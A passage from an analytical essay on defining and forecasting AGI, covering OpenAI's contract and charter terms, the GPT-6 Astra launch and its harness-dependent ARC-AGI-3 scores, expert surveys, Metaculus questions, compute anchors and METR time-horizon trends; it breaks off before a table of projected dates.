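The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%, so OpenAI would owe $10 billion on sales of $50 billion, for example. These payments alone gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Under the April terms, the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The companies' announcement did not mention AGI, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

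The partners presented the new terms as a gain in certainty and flexibility. Ordinary bargaining probably explains some of the change too, since OpenAI could now sell all its products through other clouds. Still, both companies had strong incentives to find a workable test for AGI and the money to hire anyone who might help, yet the only numerical test they reportedly agreed on measured profit.

### The promise to stop competing

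OpenAI promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

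This trigger is a forecast that the rival is more likely than not to build AGI within two years, and OpenAI never specified whose forecast counts. If the rival's engineers gave themselves a 60% chance of success in that time, OpenAI's staff put it at 40% and a forecasting website at 30%, the promise would apply on the first estimate but not on the others. OpenAI is also one of the judges, even though it would have to give up its own project if the promise applied. Waiting to see what happened wouldn't settle which estimate was right, because even if the rival took three years, 60% could still have been a sensible estimate when the engineers made it.

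OpenAI would also have to know what the rival had built in private and agree that its values were sound. Amodei runs a competitor that stresses safety, and he has said that AI may be one or two years from building its successor. But he gave no probability and was not talking about AGI as OpenAI defines it, so his remark can't show that the trigger has been met. An honest company could decide either way, and a company that preferred to keep competing could easily justify doing so.

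The charter does not appear to have changed. Willison found the same definition of AGI in a copy archived in March 2019, and the promise was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But OpenAI's newer statement of its aims leaves the promise out. On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes too far, because the charter stayed in place alongside the new principles, but collaborating on a safety problem is a much smaller commitment than ceasing to compete.

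The promise has also lost legal force. When OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, it described advancing the charter's aims as that arm's "primary fiduciary obligation", a legal duty that came ahead of returns to investors. During the 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new company adopt the charter as its principles for pursuing its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, welcomes the concession in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). But it points out that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to be legally binding.

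### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack's report and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman also predicts that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and says "it might be about this model".

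OpenAI made no such claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard points out. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the expert panel would have had to review a formal declaration of AGI, and its decision could have affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. No such review was required by September 2026, when Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded and wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal reports that he credited the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI had trained the model. He had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so Astra is unlikely to have been what convinced him.

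Altman had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Siegler, who links to the same interview, still groups him with Brockman as someone already describing the moment as it might look in hindsight, so the dismissal wasn't complete. The two executives' remarks are compatible if AGI is the name of a period in history, but then neither describes what Astra can do.

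Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. That is a strict standard, since a system could do most paid work and still lose at some children's game. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim on the grounds that no definition or measurement of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. Her objection applies equally to confident claims that Astra is not AGI.

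### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The main evidence offered for the AGI claim was ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

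ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for the same model on games that are not fully public. Each set comes from a different harness, the software that controls what a model can see and remember during a test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
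| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning from one action to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses the record when a session gets long. Its runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, against $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from keeping the reasoning between actions, and very little from thinking longer about each one.

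OpenAI had been arguing for such a setup since July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the standard harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed the low score partly to the test setup. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported, but it now publishes both kinds of result. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

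Which score to use depends on the question. Burnell and colleagues, who would test the complete system, have reason to prefer 99.9%, since customers can use the memory features too. The 62.7% score is more useful for judging how much of the ability lies in the model.

Live Science also reports that OpenAI's embargoed draft gave 98.6%, which became 99.9% on the live page. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed the shifting launch figures on developers rerunning tests under slightly different conditions until they get the best score. In this case, ARC Prize's results suggest that OpenAI switched to its best setting, since 98.6% is the adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort. The 1.3-point gain doesn't affect the verdict on AGI.

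ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it released the benchmark, it had already warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve them in the standard harness, where Astra still scores less than two-thirds of the maximum.

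### Astra under four definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. It scored 59.3% on the office tasks in Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. Business Standard, which collects these figures, describes the progress as mainly in autonomy. Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol had on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, in independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results cannot prove that Astra falls short of people. But anyone who claims that it outperforms them at *most* valuable work has to show it,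 and the public results come nowhere near doing so.

Astra does best on learning efficiency. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI by this measure. The result shows that Astra can learn one kind of game in fewer actions than a typical person, as long as the software preserves its reasoning, but the definition covers far more than one kind of game. Counting actions also measures only the experience part of Chollet's formula. Astra already had knowledge from its training, and although the games are designed to need only basic knowledge, nobody has measured how much that training helped.

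The ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues requires full marks on every ability, including storing new memories, where GPT-5 scored zero. Astra's launch results don't cover the ten abilities, so they can't be converted into a total, but they give reason to doubt its memory. Astra's score fell by more than a third when the harness stopped carrying its reasoning forward, and even the adapter only had to preserve that reasoning for the length of a game, which doesn't test whether Astra can remember something new a week later. On the public evidence, Astra hasn't met this definition, though its score could be well above GPT-5's 57%.

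Astra is more likely to count as AGI under a looser definition, but so are earlier systems. Chen and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that existing systems were already generally intelligent. If they were right, AGI arrived before Astra, and the AGI era began at least seven months before Brockman announced it.

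## Surveys and forecasting platforms

In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years. But a survey about fifteen times as large, published a month earlier, gave 2042 as the date for AGI.

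Definitions explain part of the difference. Cybernews asked about a system that can match or beat a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, while the larger survey asked about machines that beat human workers at everything. The larger survey also came out 21 months after people answered it. A survey's forecast date also depends on who replies, how the organisers word the question and how they combine the answers.

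### How a survey produces a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the larger survey four times with various collaborators. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The survey's definition, given in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), is that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist before any employer used it. Since "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, HLMI is harder to reach than AGI on most definitions.

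Each respondent supplies three points on a graph of the probability of HLMI against time. Half of them say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Suppose a researcher answers the first version with 5, 20 and 50 years, the median answers in 2023. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to her three points, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%. They then take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The survey's date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

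People usually call that date the median, but it is the year when the researchers' average probability reaches 50%, not the middle researcher's answer. If one researcher gave a 95% chance of HLMI by 2045 and another gave 5%, the average would be 50% and the published date would be 2045, though neither thinks the chance is 50%. Averaging the years instead would be worse, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that researchers gave a mean of about 784,000 years until the automation of every occupation became an even chance.

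Fitting the curves distorts some answers too. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the overall result barely changed.

These are the dates at which the averaged curve reaches 50% in each survey:

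| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the sample size and response rate for 2016. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. In the latest round, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people they had invited by mistake.

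The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 2023 forecast included a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The last column of the table comes from a question about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation counts as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour means that every occupation meets this definition.

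In 2023, the forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 69 years away from the forecast for when they could do every job. The two dates ought to be close together, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues told respondents in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues' RAND review nevertheless describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but point to two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. And before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI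 researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just considered particular occupations may well give later dates than people asked about "every task" in the abstract.

Different random groups answered the two questions, so few if any respondents had to reconcile the dates. The gap therefore doesn't mean that researchers expect 69 years to pass between the two events. It does show that a small change in wording can move the answer by decades, which makes it hard to treat either date as what researchers believe. An advocate of racing can quote 2047 and a sceptic can quote 2116 from the same survey. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has been far more widely reported.

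He combines the two questions into a single forecast, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also uses the median researcher's probability for each year instead of the mean, though he has little confidence in that choice. A combined figure is harder to quote selectively, but it doesn't explain why the answers contradict each other. His suggestion to publish the spread of answers is more useful. The middle half of researchers put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Answers about the automation of all occupations by 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so very few researchers gave a probability close to the average.

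The gap between the dates has narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey, but it is still large for two descriptions of nearly the same thing.

### Other effects of wording

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey fixes the probability or the year. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Adamczewski's figures show the same effect before any curve-fitting. The median respondent in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave it 30%. The published date averages the two groups, so changing their relative sizes would change the date even if every forecast stayed the same.

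In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. An answer of one third after ten years implies another twenty years at the same rate. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question than to the 93 years for full automation. This gives the HLMI date some support, but it assumes that each field progresses at a constant rate, and 60% of respondents said their field had progressed faster in the second half of their time there.

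Forecasts of specific achievements give less support to the big shift in HLMI forecasts in 2023. The survey includes 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, that respondents also dated in 2022. On average, the forecasts for these tasks moved one year earlier, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had also dated in 2016, 15 had moved later by 2023. Researchers may expect each task to take about as long as before but HLMI to arrive much sooner, perhaps because AI will speed up the later steps. They may also have felt differently about AI in general after ChatGPT without changing how they expected it to develop.

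### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a question about AGI to its panel, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
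- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level, so the target doesn't rise if professionals improve with the help of AI. Unlike HLMI, this definition leaves out physical work. It also allows a higher cost, but it compares the machine with better workers. The Institute's wording is inconsistent. A footnote describes the same event as a system beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

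Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a workable test, but the forecast then depends partly on how quickly other panellists recognise AGI. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects her colleagues to take three years to agree that it exists, should forecast agreement in 2043.

The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

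Without the condition, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%:

chance by 2050 = chance before 2100 × chance by 2050 if it happens before 2100 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The superforecasters' figures imply the same chance by 2047. The experts' unconditional chance reaches 50% when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so if the probability rises steadily between those years, the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. The same method gives a 20% chance by 2039.

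This is only approximate, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. Suppose three panellists give chances of 95%, 80% and 60% that it happens before 2100, and chances of 30%, 95% and 50% that it happens by 2050 if it happens before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances for 2050 are 28.5%, 76% and 30%, with a median of 30%. An exact answer requires multiplying each panellist's two numbers before taking the median.

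### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, where members of the public can post forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. One asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other asks about the first "general" one. Each requires a single system to pass four tests:

| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by text | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine |
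| Questions | 90% on puzzles that require working out what a word such as "it" refers to | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large set of exam questions |
| Technical skill | A score at the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten past exams in its training data | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
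| Learning or action | Exploring every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car with robotic hardware, from instructions written for people |

Metaculus (2023) describes the weak tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. The stronger tests only have to be possible for at least some people, according to the copy of the question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Both questions require a single unified system, so a chess program, a chatbot and a robot controller that merely share a website would not count.

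A public demonstration can settle the weak question, and so can a "confident credible statement" from the developer that its system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, Metaculus says the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" wouldn't be enough, because he didn't claim that GPT-6 Astra passes these four tests. Still, the rule gives a company with a commercial interest a role in deciding whether the forecast came true.

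Present systems probably have the skills for the written tests. GPT-5 already got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues. But it might not officially pass the SAT test, even with perfect mathematics, because a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten past exams.

The Atari test is harder to judge. Astra learnt the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than a typical person, which is encouraging, but those games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time. A system that converses fluently could also fail under hostile questioning. If Toby Walsh is right that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't, a judge needs to find only one of them. The model car task requires dexterous hardware as well as intelligence, so a system could automate all office work and still not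 count as "general AI". Both questions were still open in late July 2026.

Their dates have moved a long way since 2020, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. Sarma and colleagues say forecasts for thresholds like these have fallen from 50 years away to five. Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus median of 2039 in 2023. On 22 February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By August the median was July 2032. By the end of October, after eight months of rapid AI progress, it had moved more than three years later, to June 2033, and the middle half had widened to between October 2028 and June 2045.

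Some of that delay may be automatic, because a forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025 had to move that probability to later years once 2025 passed without it. New people also joined, taking the number of forecasters from about 1,500 to 1,800. The median then moved earlier again, to September 2032 in a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for general AI and August 2028 for weakly general AI.

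A case for racing that cites August 2028 relies on a forecast of when a single system will be able to hold a conversation, pass an entrance exam and explore an Atari game.

### Who answers and what they stand to lose

Early surveys showed that results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 people in a well-known earlier survey were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who attend such conferences may know more about the subject, but they are also more likely to think that AGI is achievable. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of attendees at three AI conferences, in which those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and expressed less uncertainty.

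AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting everyone who published at the chosen venues and revealing little about the topic in advance. Most of them still don't reply. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, but most of these experts were giving fairly quick answers to a question outside their daily work. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

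The latest survey probably underrepresents the companies building the most advanced systems, because, as Portfolio reports, they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. A survey with more company staff would therefore probably give an earlier date.

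It is less clear whether it would be a better date. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress, and many own shares. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Some of that gap may reflect real knowledge about software work, which is unusually easy for AI to do, but the staff may not be as well informed about plumbing or nursing.

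Respondents also have little reason to take care over distant dates. AI Impacts pays researchers for taking part, whatever they answer. Metaculus's question about general AI can stay open until 24 December 2199, too late for today's forecasters to earn points from it. Someone who says 2060 will probably never suffer professionally for being wrong, but an unfashionable answer can embarrass them immediately.

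Superforecasters are a partial remedy because they have a record of accurate forecasts, though mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, finds limited evidence that this skill extends to technical subjects such as AI or to the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that models had outpaced most panellists' benchmark forecasts even in the near term.

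### Whether the direction is more reliable than the date

Even if all these criticisms are right, the change in the forecasts could still be informative. If a particular wording always adds 20 years to researchers' answers, it doesn't affect the difference between two surveys that both use it. Sarma and colleagues make a version of this argument. They point out that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence.

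The AI Impacts surveys are fairly reliable on this point. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, which might have produced the earlier date, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the full sample. Researchers who had to name years also gave significantly earlier dates than those asked to do so in 2022, so the shift doesn't depend on mixing two kinds of question. If staff at the leading companies now make up a smaller share of the sample, the true shift among AI researchers may be larger than the surveys show.

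Independence is the weaker part of the argument. Everyone who answers these questions saw ChatGPT and reads much the same news. Some also read one another's forecasts. The background text of Metaculus's weak question, for example, cites surveys of AI researchers, including one in which half the researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2040. When forecasters learn from surveys, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The agreement has also been incomplete, since Metaculus's general AI date moved later during 2025.

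Extrapolating the change would also be a mistake. Between the 2016 survey and the one in December 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. That is more than three years for every year that passed, a rate that would bring the wait to zero around 2030. But a sensible forecast already allows for the progress a researcher expects, so only surprises should change it. A researcher who expects to answer 2035 in the next survey has no good reason to answer 2042 now. The shift since 2022 is good evidence that AI advanced faster than researchers had expected, but the next surprise could move their dates in either direction.

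## Forecasts computed from trends

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI instead of asking people for one. They choose a quantity that is growing, estimate its growth rate, decide what level would amount to AGI, and work out when the trend will reach that level. If they publish their inputs, anyone can change one and see how far the date moves. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. They want outsiders to test these models as rigorously as climate models are tested, because the forecasts influence investment.

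### Computation and the human brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she looked to biology for comparisons, which she called anchors.

One anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ basic operations a second, and a person needs about 30 years (10⁹ seconds) to become a skilled adult, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Another is the computation performed by every nervous system in evolutionary history, around 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra's other anchors fall between these two. Most of them estimate how much training a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need, given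 how machine learning worked in 2020.

She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution for the computation required. She then estimated how much computation a developer could afford each year as chips became cheaper, algorithms became more efficient and budgets grew. Her median estimate for when a developer could afford the required computation was around 2050.

The raw anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast date depends largely on how they are weighted. If affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every four years, a requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by 12 years. Moving from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor delays it by 68. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argued in 2021 that the comparison was uninformative, because brains and computers work so differently that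 the computation required by one is no guide to the computation required by the other.

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, defended the anchors as a way to set limits on the date rather than pinpoint it. That is a fairer use, though the lower limit hasn't held up well. Developers have since trained language models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and none has transformed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did.

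In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. One of her main reasons was that she was now forecasting a less demanding system, which could automate AI research and so bring about the remaining advances. Part of the shift therefore came from a change in what she was forecasting rather than from new evidence about the brain.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. For its best-known measure, METR judges a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

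METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. A model then attempts each task six times, and software scores most of the results. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the model's successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is:

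chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes from METR's data file. These values imply that b is about 0.6, which gives the model a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a forty-hour one. The curve would also put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks.

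A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

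| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
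| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the series in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The last three come from Metavert. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered the estimated horizon of Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to 4.9 and that of Opus 4.6 from 14.5 to 12. If horizons double every four months, the change for Opus 4.6 equals about one month of progress.

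### How fast the horizon doubles

Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend on which years and tasks they include. METR's original study, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months. The January 2026 estimates are 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The figure since 2024 would have been 109 days with the old set of tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024.

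Part of the recent speed may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models were passing through this easier range in 2024, when the fastest trend begins.

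That can't be the whole explanation, because the pace continued afterwards. The horizon grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve hours for Opus 4.6 in just under a year, doubling about every 14 weeks. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be nearly five months, still shorter than in the long-run trend.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

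To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, a curve that crosses 50% at 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one that crosses at 60. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than eleven times the lower limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

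In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12 hours literally either, but she still concludes that her January forecast for the year was much too low. The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One untested bias is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best engineers, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could distort the doubling time as well.

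METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest results and describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

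### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time to any target is:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so from 12 hours to a work-year is log₂(2,000 ÷ 12), or 7.4 doublings. Starting from the 80% horizon of 70 minutes, it takes 10.7. Counting from February 2026 gives these dates for a horizon of one work-year:

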